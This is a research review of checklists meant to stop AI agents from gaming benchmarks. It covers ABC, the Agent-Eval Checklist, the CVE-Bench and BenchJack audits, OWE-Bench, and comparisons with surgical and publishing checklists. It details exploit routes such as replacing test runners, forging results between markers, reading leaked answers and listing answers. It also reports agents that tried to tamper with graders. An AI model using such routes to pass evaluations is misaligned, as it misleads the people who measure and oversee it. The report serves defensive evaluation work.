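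For unit tests, a reviewer using ABC would check whether people had verified the tests and whether the tests cover enough of the code. A reviewer using the Agent-Eval Checklist would instead check whether the agent can edit the tests, replace the program that runs them or change the log of results.

The newer checklist also divides broad requirements into specific ones. ABC has one item on isolating the agent from the answers, while the Agent-Eval Checklist has six questions on isolation. One requires the harness to copy the agent's work out of its environment before inspecting it. Another requires a check that nobody has altered the grading programs since the test began.

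But the Agent-Eval Checklist barely covers cases where the grader rejects correct work. Its question on number formats would catch a grader that accepts "1000" but not "1,000". It doesn't cover ambiguous instructions, wrong reference answers or live websites that change, all of which ABC covers. A benchmark could therefore satisfy all 30 questions and still understate what agents can do.

### Broader checklists and CAISI's advice

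The earlier checklists cover benchmarks in general and give gaming much less attention. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) sets out 46 criteria based on published research and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. The criteria cover a benchmark's life from design to maintenance, and a benchmark earns 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each. Across 24 benchmarks, the average score was 10.8 for design and 6.2 for implementation. Fourteen of the 24 did not repeat their evaluations or report any statistical uncertainty.

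BetterBench adds some protection against training on test items by asking designers to encrypt the items or mark them with a canary string, and to include a task that can reveal whether a model has trained on the benchmark. It also asks them to report the score expected from random guessing. Reuel and colleagues discuss resistance to gaming but leave it out of the scored criteria, along with other considerations that depend on context or are hard for outsiders to verify. They also acknowledge that designers could game BetterBench itself by meeting only the easy criteria.

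HOW2BENCH is a 55-item checklist for code benchmarks. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025; first titled "How Should I Build a Benchmark?") presents it with a survey of 672 benchmarks from 2014 to 2025. About 80% of these did not address contamination, 82.5% did not address how much of the code their tests covered, and about two thirds of the evaluations were never repeated. HOW2BENCH has an item for each problem, but many items begin with "Consider", so a designer could tick "Consider data contamination issues" without changing anything.

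One HOW2BENCH item tells designers to make their test cases or reference data public. This conflicts with measures against gaming, because agents and training programs can then reach them. ABC allows designers to publish part of the benchmark and keep a private test set.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) draws on a review of 445 benchmarks to present a checklist for construct validity, which is whether a test measures the concept it claims to measure. Its most useful addition is the rule that designers should publish their completed checklist as an appendix and explain every item they skipped, so that readers can judge the reasons.

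CAISI recommends a set of practices, many of them for the people who run benchmarks. Like the Agent-Eval Checklist, they cover internet access. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, but in hacking tests it lets agents install software and visit approved sites. It also suggests adding hidden checks, such as tests with different values from those the agent can see, and reviewing transcripts for cheating.

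CAISI also found that its own rules were unclear. One prompt for a hacking test forbade agents to look up further details of a software vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable for them to download and study the source code. Its new prompt explicitly allows this and still bans published attack code. CAISI recommends stating all the rules that evaluators will enforce, and no others. With clearer rules, its AI reviewers raised fewer false alarms.

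Benchmark documentation should also state the intended settings. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading the other evaluators' published transcripts.

### Which items are meant to stop which kind of gaming

The table matches the main ways of gaming a benchmark to the relevant items in ABC and the Agent-Eval Checklist, which are listed by code.

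| Way of gaming | ABC | Agent-Eval Checklist | Other guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing private variants and publishing the best | None | None | None |
| Leaving out bad runs or failed tasks | None | Keep failed and crashed tasks in the total (S3) | CAISI: share transcripts and settings |
| Training on the test tasks | Private test set (R.3), regular updates (R.4) | None | Reuel and colleagues: canary string or encryption |
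| Finding answers in the test environment | Clear leftovers (T.4), isolate answers (T.5) | Keep answers out of the agent's files (I2) | CAISI: remove version history and other leaks |
| Looking up answers online | Isolate answers (T.5), if applied to the internet | Limit internet access (P3) | CAISI: offline tests or approved sites |
| Putting solutions in the scaffold | Private test set (R.3) | None | CAISI: share transcripts |
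| Passing incomplete tests | Check and measure tests (O.d.1, O.d.2), vary inputs (O.e.1 to O.e.3) | Try wrong answers on the grader (S5) | Cao and colleagues: code coverage; CAISI: hidden checks |
| Guessing or listing answers | O.b.2, O.b.3, O.h.2 | Stricter matching (S1, S2) | Reuel and colleagues: report the random score |
| Passing by doing nothing | Complex end states (O.g.3), trivial agents (R.13) | Null agent on every task (L3) | None |
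| Misleading an AI judge | O.c.1, O.c.2 | J1 to J5 | None |
| Changing tests, grader or results | T.5, T.10 | Most isolation, input and permission questions | CAISI: protect files used in scoring |

An item in a cell doesn't guarantee protection, because reviewers can apply it narrowly. For example, reviewers decided that Cybench met ABC's isolation item because its agents couldn't reach the container with the answers, but they didn't count the walkthroughs that agents could find online.

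### What benchmark designers cannot control

The first few rows of the table are nearly empty because they concern what AI developers do, and the checklists are mainly for benchmark designers. Reuel and colleagues point out that designers can't force developers to respect a canary string. Designers also can't decide which results a company publishes. Reuel and colleagues suggest that independent bodies could publish results, or that government contracts or laws could require standard reporting.

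Statistical reporting doesn't solve the problem of developers publishing only their best result. If a developer tests 50 variants that each have a true pass rate of 50% on 500 tasks, and their errors are independent, the best will score about 55%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 50.6% to 59.4%, so the developer could meet ABC's item on statistical significance with an interval that excludes the true value. A correct interval has to account for the other 49 results, which readers may not know about.

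Leaderboard operators have more power than benchmark designers to prevent gaming, because they can set conditions for entry. But the current rules at Terminal-Bench and Arena don't reveal how many variants a developer tried and discarded.

### A flight-booking benchmark under review

An invented example shows how a review might work. A benchmark has 200 tasks in which an agent helps airline customers. In 140 tasks it should change a booking, in 40 it should refuse a request that the fare rules forbid, and in 20 it should answer a question. The agent has a command line and access to a booking database. The grader compares the customer's bookings with a reference copy and searches the agent's replies for any required text.

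**Null agent (R.13 and L3).** The reviewer runs a null agent, which ends every conversation immediately. It scores 20% because it passes all 40 refusal tasks, where the bookings should stay unchanged. The designers then require the agent to record on a form which of the airline's 30 fare rules forbids the request, and they explain the form in the instructions. The null agent now scores zero, and an agent that picks rules at random would pass one or two of the 40 tasks.

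**Reference solver (T.9).** A script makes the correct changes for all 200 tasks but passes only 194. In four of the failed tasks, the reference copy leaves out a change fee. The other two fail because they use today's date, and their flights have already departed. The designers add the missing fees and set the benchmark's clock to a fixed date, and the script then passes every task.

**Leftover state (T.4).** The reviewer runs the same script with the tasks in two different orders. Nine results change because the harness resets the bookings but not the seats that earlier tasks reserved. The designers then start a fresh database for each task and repeat the comparison.

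**Access to answers (T.5 and I2).** From the agent's command line, the reviewer searches for text from the reference copies and finds the copies in a folder that the grader uses later. The designers move the grader and the folder to another machine, and the harness copies the bookings there for grading after the agent has finished.

**Listing answers (O.b.2 and S1).** In one task, a customer asks how many bags they may bring, and the answer must contain "2". The reviewer writes an agent that answers every question with all the numbers from 0 to 100, and it passes 12 of the 20 question tasks. The designers then tell agents to enter the final answer in a separate field, and change the grader to require the whole field to match the correct answer.

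**Unwanted changes (O.g.2).** The reviewer alters the reference solver so that it makes each correct change and also cancels another customer's flight. The solver still passes because the grader checks only the first customer's bookings. The designers then extend the check to the whole database, except for details that legitimately vary, such as the time of a change.

**Odd results (T.10).** In a trial, a weak agent passes 90% of the most complicated rebookings but only 40% of the simple ones. The transcripts show that when the agent tries an unsuitable flight on a complicated task, the error message names the right one. The designers shorten the message so that it no longer names the flight, then run the trial again, since the agent may have had other advantages on those tasks.

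Before the review, an agent that answered every request with a list of numbers would have scored 26% by passing 40 refusal tasks and 12 question tasks. It would now score zero. But a developer could still train on all 200 tasks if they were public, or test 50 variants of an agent and publish only the best score.

### Items a program can test and items that need judgement

Six of the seven checks in the example involve running a program whose result anyone can reproduce. Other items also allow a direct test:

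- A reviewer can try to edit the test files from inside the agent's environment.
- A reviewer can try to open a website that should be blocked.
- A program can measure how much of the code the tests cover.
- An AI judge can grade the same answers several times, and people can compare its verdicts with their own.

Designers can repeat these tests automatically whenever they change the benchmark.

A benchmark that fails a test for gaming has a flaw, but passing rules out only the method tried. For example, a null agent should score zero on SWE-bench Verified, yet a patch that adds one file could pass almost every task. Code coverage has a similar limit, because it shows which lines ran, not whether the tests would detect a wrong result.

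Other items require the reviewer to judge whether a task requires the ability being measured, whether the tests are good enough, which powers an agent needs, and whether an unusual result deserves investigation. In the example, the check for odd results began with a program's output, but a person had to notice the pattern and find the cause.

ABC's own assessments show that such judgements are uncertain, and that two careful reviewers could score the same benchmark differently. WebArena lost the point for T.10, although the stated reason is that the reviewers found no vulnerabilities. SWE-bench Verified received the point for human checks of its tests, although the reviewers noted that the paper mentions no such checks. Zhu and colleagues use the answers left in KernelBench's memory to illustrate the item on leftover data, but they passed KernelBench on that item and deducted the point for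 isolating answers instead.

Reviewers agree more easily on what a benchmark's documentation contains. When Cao and colleagues had two people label each of the 672 benchmarks, their agreement was between 0.76 and 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the labellers were recording only whether a paper mentioned a practice, such as checking for contamination, and did not have to decide whether it worked.

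## Whether checklists have reduced gaming in agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues tested a checklist directly by applying it to CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack vulnerable web applications, and measuring what changed.

### CVE-Bench before and after its revision

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) published the original *CVE-Bench* in March 2025. Kang (2025), in a talk with the same title, describes 40 vulnerable systems and eight kinds of attack. Agents succeeded about 10% of the time in the "zero-day" setting, where they must find the vulnerability themselves. Several of the benchmark's makers also worked on ABC and used CVE-Bench as the checklist's case study. Zhu and colleagues report two faults in CVE-Bench.

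One flaw was in the grading of time-based SQL injection. In this attack, the attacker slips a command into a database query that makes the database pause if some condition is true. The attacker can tell from the delay whether the condition is true, and so work out the contents of the database without seeing them. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log. But a command can appear in the log without running, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw inflated measured performance by 32.5 percentage points.

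The other fault was in the grading of attacks that make a web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted the server, and the agent could contact it directly because it was on the same network. When the designers blocked direct requests, success rates fell by 10 points.

A score of about 10% can't be inflated by 32.5 percentage points, so these figures can't describe errors in the originally reported scores. Both percentages correspond to whole numbers of the 40 systems (13 and four), so they may come from running the whole benchmark with stronger agents or with a version still in development.

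The case study shows that people using ABC can find and close serious loopholes, but the checklist items don't match these faults well. Zhu and colleagues classify the injection fault under O.g.1, which covers whether the grader recognises every state that a successful agent could reach. That item concerns graders that reject good work, but this fault let bad work pass. They found the open server while working on T.9, the reference solver, when they noticed that agents always passed that attack, though investigating odd results falls under T.10. The checklist seems to have helped mainly by making its users run the benchmark and study the results. These users also knew the benchmark better than an outside reviewer would.

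CAISI found different loopholes, such as overloading a server, in its internal version of CVE-Bench. It had built this version from some of the public tasks and some private ones, and doesn't specify which had the loopholes. CAISI had not yet adopted the developers' new release, so its finding doesn't show that the revision failed. But neither of the two repairs described above would stop an agent from overloading a server.

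In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, posted under the name ddkang, the developers write that ABC guided the changes in the new release and that two major fixes lowered agents' success rates. These fixes are probably the two repairs from the case study. According to CAISI, several of the updates were necessary to close loopholes that models could use to cheat.

A more recent complaint is that some scores are too low. Bulanek (2026), in *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*, reports that the grader crashed on several targets and the harness recorded those runs as failed attacks. Bulanek runs a company that sells security testing. Its agent had reported critical findings on those targets, but that doesn't prove its attacks worked. It is unclear whether the fault affects version 2.0.

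| Finding | Version of CVE-Bench | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepted a pause command that never ran | Before the ABC revision | 32.5 points too high |
| Agent could contact the forbidden server itself | Before the ABC revision | 10 points too high |
| Agent could pass without the intended vulnerability | CAISI's internal version, without the 2.0 changes | 4.8% of runs |
| Crashed grader counted as a failed attack | Unclear | Too low, by an unknown amount |

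### ABC's scores and the exploits found later

Zhu and colleagues also scored ten finished benchmarks in 2025, and later work has tested some of those judgements. The checklist items that matter most for gaming are T.5, on keeping answers away from the agent, and T.10, on finding flaws in the implementation. BenchJack later audited four of the ten benchmarks, and CAISI found leaked answers on a fifth, Cybench. All five had passed T.5, and all except WebArena had passed T.10.

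| Benchmark | Reason ABC's reviewers gave for passing T.5 | What others found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The agent can't reach the host's files or the answers | Fixes in the version history; a file in the patch can change test results |
| MLE-bench | The submission process is separate from the agent's environment | Anyone can work out the test answers from public data |
| OSWorld | Virtual machines separate the agent from the answers | The grader ran a setting from the agent's machine as code |
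| WebArena | The agent can't reach the files with the answers | The agent's browser could open those files |
| Cybench | The agent can't directly reach the container with the answers | An answer in a configuration file; walkthroughs online |

BenchJack's exploits passed more than 98% of the tasks on each of the first four benchmarks. GAIA had also passed both items, but Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that an exploit agent scored about 98% on it without solving any tasks.

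Zhu and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to later versions of the benchmarks, and the answer in Cybench's configuration file may have been specific to CAISI's set-up. But a later update is unlikely to have introduced the WebArena browser's access to local files or the way SWE-bench runs its tests, because both are basic features. The project's website lists the same task validity scores for these five benchmarks as the 2025 paper.

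In some cases the checklist item was sound, but the reviewers applied it too narrowly. Item T.5 covers the leaked answers on WebArena and MLE-bench, and the fixes in SWE-bench's version history. In giving their reasons, the reviewers described where the answers are stored but mentioned no attempt to access them as an agent would, which would have quickly exposed the WebArena flaw.

In other cases ABC had no suitable item. The file that passes SWE-bench Verified and the code that OSWorld's grader ran both change the verdict without revealing answers. T.10 could cover them in principle, but it relies on designers looking for strange results in trial runs, so it works only if an agent in the trial happens to find the flaw.

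The newer Agent-Eval Checklist covers both in its questions on isolation and input handling. This isn't independent evidence that the checklist works, because its makers based it on known exploits, including the one for SWE-bench. A fairer test would be whether it catches exploits discovered after it was written.

Several of ABC's other judgements have held up. The reviewers gave Cybench credit for secret strings that are hard to guess, and none of the models' guesses in CAISI's logs was right. They marked WebArena down because an agent could pass by listing many possible answers and because its AI judge had no protection against manipulation. BenchJack found both flaws in the version it audited in 2026, so publishing the criticisms had not led to a repair in that version.

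### What happened when researchers patched the benchmarks

The Berkeley researchers who built BenchJack also tried to repair the ten benchmarks they had broken. For each benchmark, they gave a coding agent the working exploit and the list of flaws and told it to patch the code. They then reran the original exploit. Finally, BenchJack audited the patched version from scratch and tried to build a new exploit. Claude Code did both the attacking and the patching.

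Almost all the original exploits stopped working. New exploits were often nearly as effective, as these figures from *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* show.

| Benchmark | Passed by the original exploit, before patching | Passed by a new exploit, after one round of patching |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 (100%) | 17 of 17 (100%) |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 (99%) | 74 of 75 (99%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 (100%) | 228 of 241 (95%) |
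| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 (90%) | 79 of 88 (90%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 (100%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 (99%) | 3,487 of 5,030 (69%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 (100%) | 171 of 731 (23%) |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 (33%) | 135 of 903 (15%) |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 (100%) | 29 of 369 (8%) |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 (100%) | 52 of 812 (6%) |

Only the last four fell by more than half. If the researchers had tested the patches only against the original exploits, they would have concluded that nearly all ten benchmarks were safe. Benchmark makers run the same risk when they fix a reported loophole and check only that the reported method no longer works.

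The researchers put those four benchmarks through three rounds of attack and repair. The share of tasks that BenchJack could pass fell below 10% on all of them and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. (The paper's abstract gives the starting point as "near 100%", but AgentBench started at 33%.)

### Why six benchmarks needed a redesign

Most of the failed patches tried to protect a grader that the agent could still change. On Terminal-Bench, the patch put secret random markers around the test results so that the agent couldn't forge them. But the agent had full control of the machine and replaced the program that runs the tests, so false results appeared between genuine markers. The patch for SkillsBench deleted small files that looked like fake test tools, and the new exploit used bigger files. On SWE-bench Verified, the patch banned a list of configuration files, and the new exploit used code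 in an ordinary part of the project that the tests load.

NetArena runs the agent's code in the same process as the grader. The patch restored the grader's own functions after the agent's code had run, but not those in a software library that the grader and the agent's code shared. The agent changed a function in that library so that every comparison came out equal.

The test conditions partly explain FrontierSWE's result. The auditors couldn't download the benchmark's real environments, so they used almost empty ones. Some test programs therefore stopped before the new protections started, and the score that the exploit had written in advance counted. But the exploit also worked when the protections did run, because the agent could replace the programs they relied on.

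The researchers conclude that patches hold when a different user, process or container produces what the grader reads, so that the agent can't write it. For example, exploits initially scored 100% on both SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified, but the patch for Pro cut off the network, made the workspace read-only and moved the program that reads the test log outside the agent's container. A new exploit then failed on all 465 tasks that don't use Python. It still passed 171 of the 266 Python tasks (64%) because the agent's code could influence the environment that produced the log.

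MLE-bench shows that separating the agent from the grader doesn't always prevent gaming. The patch removed the private answers from the agent's container, but a new exploit used row numbers left in the public test files to look up the answers in the original Kaggle data, which anyone can download. To fix this, the designers would have to remove everything that links a test item to its public source.

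ABC's task validity scores would have been a poor guide to which benchmarks could be repaired. After one round of patching, new exploits still passed 80% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified and 99% on MLE-bench, which had validity scores of 100 and 90. On OSWorld and WebArena, which scored 80 and 40, the exploits' pass rate fell to 8% and 6%. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, but the result makes sense because WebArena lost most of its points for problems that have little to do with security, such as unclear tasks and limits on outside services.

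Many of these problems fall under the first question in the Agent-Eval Checklist, which asks whether the grader runs outside the agent's environment. This suggests that designers should use the checklist before they start building, since separating the grader from the environment later can mean rebuilding the benchmark. But the experiment didn't test the checklist, because the coding agent worked from finished exploits, which are much more specific than the checklist's 30 general questions.

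### Patches that also block honest work

A patch can lower the success rate of exploits by making a task impossible for everyone, as one did on MLE-bench. In a competition about recognising cacti in aerial photographs, the cutoff for a gold medal is a perfect score of 1.0. The patch required agents to beat the cutoff instead of matching it, so even an honest agent with perfect predictions can't win gold. The exploit's perfect submission won only silver after the change, and the researchers list this among the patches that worked.

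OSWorld has a larger problem of this kind. On some tasks, the grader takes the expected result from the agent's own virtual machine, so the agent can change both the expected result and the result being graded. The patch gives these tasks a score of zero whatever the agent does. With another patch, the grader accepts an answer that a task is impossible only if the agent has taken at least three other actions first. An agent that recognises an impossible task sooner fails, while BenchJack's new exploit got around the check by waiting for a few steps.

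The ban on configuration files in SWE-bench Verified has a similar drawback, because a real repair might need to change some of the banned files, such as those that hold a project's settings.

The zero for OSWorld therefore reflects both real protection and tasks that no longer measure anything. The paper reports how many tasks an exploit could still pass after patching, but not how many a correct solution could still pass. As with stricter graders, a patch improves the measurement only if it prevents more false passes than it causes false failures.

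### A benchmark that its makers attacked during construction

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), released in November 2026, is an example of a benchmark with security built in from the start. It comes from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to work on AI. It has 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database, designing an electric aircraft or turning drawings into three-dimensional models, and gives an agent between 4 and 18 hours for each.

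The makers took several of the precautions that the checklists recommend, although they describe them as their own review process and not as an application of ABC or the Agent-Eval Checklist:

- When the agent finishes, the harness copies only the files that the task asks for. A separate, offline grader then tests them with a clean copy of the checking code.
- The grader uses hidden cases as well as those the agent could see, and no AI judges.
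- Agents can search a copy of the web from 1 October 2026, before the tasks were public, but can't download anything.
- Missing or invalid submissions have to receive the lowest score, and the unchanged starting files have to receive the expected baseline.
- Before accepting a task, the makers told agents to get the highest score they could without doing the work. In some of these trials the agents could read the grader's code.

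The scoring formula also removes most of the reward for trivial work. If r is the score from the grader, b the baseline and c an estimate of the best achievable result, the published score is

(r − b) / (c − b),

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. An agent that hands in the starting files therefore gets zero. In one drawing task, the makers set the baseline at the score an agent would get by copying a public example.

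After the evaluation, AI reviewers read all 2,912 runs by 14 models, and people checked every finding that counted. They identified attempts to exploit the benchmark in 38 runs, or 1.3%. Including another 11 borderline runs would bring the rate to 1.7%. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, with 11 attempts in 208 runs. Seven of those attempts were on one task.

| What the agents tried | Result |
|---|---|
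| Tampering with the grader or the program that collects the files | Never raised a score |
| Guessing the secret numbers used to generate hidden cases | Failed |
| Writing special shortcuts for the visible test programs (seven runs) | Failed the hidden checks |
| Copying public example shapes in a drawing task (ten runs) | Six earned some reward |
| Storing data outside the permitted folder in a chip programming task (two runs) | Both earned a reward |

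Cole and colleagues set the scores of the eight rewarded runs to zero, which lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and changed no ranks. Three of the six rewarded copies had already scored zero after the formula subtracted the baseline, and the others had scored 3 to 21 points on that task.

This is encouraging, because the agents had hours to look for weaknesses and several tried to tamper with the grader. But it's unclear whether the design caused the low rate of attempts. Cole and colleagues counted an attempt only if the agent's commands revealed its purpose, and recorded ambiguous cases and searches for the benchmark's solutions separately. Other audits used broader definitions and different tasks. Attacking the tasks in advance also didn't remove every loophole, as the copied shapes show.

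OWE-Bench offers better evidence about one precaution, hidden test cases. On 21 tasks, Cole and colleagues graded the same submissions on both visible and hidden cases, and scores were 18 points higher on the visible ones. If the benchmark had used only visible cases, Gemini 4 Argon would have ranked fifth instead of eighth. About one in seven software submissions passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden ones.

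Only part of the 18-point gap is gaming. On two tasks, the hidden cases deliberately come from different machines or regions, and without those two tasks the gap is 12 points. On tasks where the makers drew the visible and hidden cases in the same way, it is about 11. Agents can also unintentionally fit their work too closely to the visible examples, and hidden cases reveal this as well as deliberate shortcuts. The gap might be larger if agents knew that only the visible cases counted.

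### Comparisons that are still missing

None of this work compares benchmarks built with a checklist to similar benchmarks built without one. CVE-Bench improved after its makers used ABC, but they might have found the same faults by spending the same time on ordinary testing. OWE-Bench used experienced designers and three human reviewers for each task, so its results, apart from the comparison of hidden and visible cases, can't be attributed to any one measure.

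A proper trial would randomly assign design teams to work with or without a checklist, give them equal time, and then have other people attack the benchmarks they produce. The sample size would have to be the number of benchmarks, not tasks, because a single flaw can break every task in a benchmark. Suppose attackers can break 90% of ordinary benchmarks almost completely, as BenchJack did with nine out of ten, and a checklist lowers this to 45%. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, the trial would need about 16 benchmarks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the checklist lowered the figure only to 70%, the trial would need about 62 in each group.

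The attackers should be independent of the designers and of each other. ABC's makers tested it on their own benchmark, OWE-Bench's makers ran their own audit, and BenchJack used the same coding agent for attack and defence. If that agent misses a kind of flaw when attacking, it will probably also fail to fix it. The result also depends on the attacker's skill and effort. Buntz reports that the exploit agent scored 73% on OSWorld in April 2026, while BenchJack's published exploit passes every task. BenchJack failed to break the patched OSWorld and WebArena, but another attacker might succeed.

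A trial would also have to check that the protected tasks still measure ability. For each task, the researchers could run a correct solution, a second correct solution that works differently, and a plausible wrong one, before and after the changes. After a good repair, both correct solutions would still pass and the wrong one would fail. Zhu and colleagues had cybersecurity experts confirm the improvement to CVE-Bench, and OWE-Bench's developers checked that starting files earned the expected score. The patched versions of BenchJack's ten benchmarks need similar checks, starting with the OSWorld tasks on which every agent now scores zero.

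## What trials in medicine and research publishing show about checklists

Nobody has run a controlled trial of checklists for agent benchmarks, but researchers have tested them in surgery and scientific publishing. The measured benefits range from a large fall in deaths to almost nothing.

### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The operating team confirms them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For instance, the team confirms who the patient is, which operation they need and whether they have had antibiotics in the past hour.

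*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to Canada. The in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

The hospitals received much more than a checklist. Each had a full-time data collector and a local project leader. The researchers told the project leaders which safety steps staff had been missing, visited every hospital and helped train its staff. Three hospitals also changed where they gave antibiotics, to avoid delays on the wards.

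The study tracked six of the safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. That increase doesn't always explain the results at individual hospitals. At one hospital, about 94% of patients received all six steps both before and after, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another, no patient received all six in either period, and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. However, the share of patients there who received antibiotics correctly rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, which could explain much of the improvement.

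Better teamwork, which the study couldn't measure, may explain the rest. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The result held after Haynes and colleagues adjusted for whether an observer was in the room, but staff could know about the study without seeing an observer. The study had no control group, so it can't separate these causes.

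### Mandatory adoption in Ontario

In July 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with those in the three months after.

| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario study |
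|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths, before → after | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications, before → after | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |
| Share who went home the same day | About 10% | About 61% |

Neither of the Ontario changes was statistically significant. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The checklist may therefore have cut the odds of death by up to a fifth, but a fall of nearly half, as in the 2009 study, is very unlikely.

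### Why the two studies disagree

Ontario's patients had safer operations, about a fifth of them on the eyes, so there was less harm to prevent. But Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths among emergency patients either (4.51% before the checklist and 4.12% after). Hospital wealth may also matter. In the four high-income hospitals of the 2009 study, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance, although complications fell significantly.

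Hospitals also differed in how they introduced the checklist. Nearly all of Ontario's hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province didn't require formal team training. Urbach and colleagues point out that most other studies that found large benefits had combined a checklist with extensive training or used a much longer set of checks.

A third possibility is that staff didn't use the list properly. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death fell by 77% for patients whose checklist was fully completed, but didn't fall for those whose checklist was incomplete or missing. Much of this contrast probably comes from differences between the patients. For example, staff may skip the list when someone needs surgery immediately.

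The early studies may also have overstated the benefit of checklists if hospitals with good results were more likely to publish them. Results varied in Ontario, where six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting a checklist and three had significantly more.

The Ontario study has weaknesses too. It had no control group, and it relied on administrative records, which can miss complications. In a reply published by Longwoods, a group that included people who had helped to introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the study's methods and feared that the study would harm patients.

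### Ticked boxes and completed steps

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010 and in at least 98% after that. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted such figures in an editorial reported in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

Later research supports that doubt. For *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (2024), Facey, Baxter and colleagues observed 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital that reported to Ontario's health ministry. Nurses often ticked every box before the surgeon made the first cut. Teams rarely held the final debriefing, but the records that nurses showed the researchers always had its boxes ticked.

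The nurses had reasons to record a false "yes". If they left a box empty, the hospital could send the record back weeks later as the nurse's error. Many thought the software wouldn't let them finish a record without answering "yes". They also had little power to make a surgeon go through the list. The ministry used the compliance figure in funding decisions, but nobody audited it, so a false "yes" spared the nurse the trouble that an honest "no" would have caused.

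*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared checklist records with video of 45 operations in Copenhagen. The video reviewers counted 47% of the checklist items as completed, but the records showed 89%. So at least 42 of every 89 ticks, nearly half, were for items that the reviewers counted as missed. The reviewers counted an item as completed only if somebody mentioned it aloud at the right time, so staff may have done some of the others silently. But staff had agreed to the recording and might have been more careful than usual.

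Hospitals can improve adherence to a checklist. ECRI (2014) describes a children's hospital that raised adherence from 30% to 96% of operations over two years. The hospital adapted the list with its staff, clarified the definitions and standardised how teams went through it. The rise in adherence doesn't show whether patients did better.

### A randomised trial of the ARRIVE checklist

The ARRIVE guidelines set out what a paper on animal experiments should report, such as how researchers assigned animals to groups. In 2015, the journal PLOS ONE took part in a trial of whether a checklist makes authors follow them. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) randomly divided 1,689 submitted manuscripts into two groups. The journal asked authors in one group to complete a checklist giving the page where they had covered each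 item, and handled the other group as usual.

The journal eventually accepted 672 of the papers. Each paper then went to two trained reviewers, who checked it against 38 requirements without knowing which group it belonged to.

| Result | No checklist request | Checklist request |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that met all requirements | 0% | 0% |
| Median share of requirements met | 36.8% | 39.5% |
| Described the animals' living conditions | 52.1% | 74.1% |
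| Reported whether assignment to groups was random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Reported whether assessors knew the animals' groups | 18.8% | 19.2% |

The median improved by about one requirement out of 38, and only the description of living conditions improved significantly. The difference in reporting random assignment comes from an exploratory analysis that Hair and colleagues didn't test for significance. The trial was also too small to reliably detect modest improvements in single requirements. The request delayed papers in that group, which spent a median of nine days in the editorial office instead of six.

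Most authors complied with the request, with 301 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group having a completed checklist, and results for those papers were similar. But nobody at the journal compared the answers with the papers. Hair and colleagues contrast this with the Nature journals, where reporting improved after editors became closely involved in enforcing a checklist, though that evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons. They also cite a randomised trial in which applying reporting guidelines during peer review improved the final manuscripts.

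### The reproducibility checklist at NeurIPS

Machine learning researchers have less evidence about their own checklists. In 2019, the NeurIPS conference required authors to complete a checklist on reproducibility, which is whether others can repeat the work and get the same result. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) report in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that about 40% of the 6,743 submissions claimed to include code. At least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers, which leaves about 770 unconfirmed claims. Some of those may have been true, since reviewers can overlook a file or link.

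Other answers were hard to interpret. Authors said they had clearly defined their statistics for 87% of papers, but that error bars, which show the uncertainty of a result, didn't apply for 36%.

Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019, but the conference had also introduced a policy that expected authors to supply code, so the rise can't all be attributed to the checklist. Pineau and colleagues conclude that they had no firm evidence of an effect on the quality of papers, and they leave open whether the answers were accurate.

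### Gaming an AI checklist assistant

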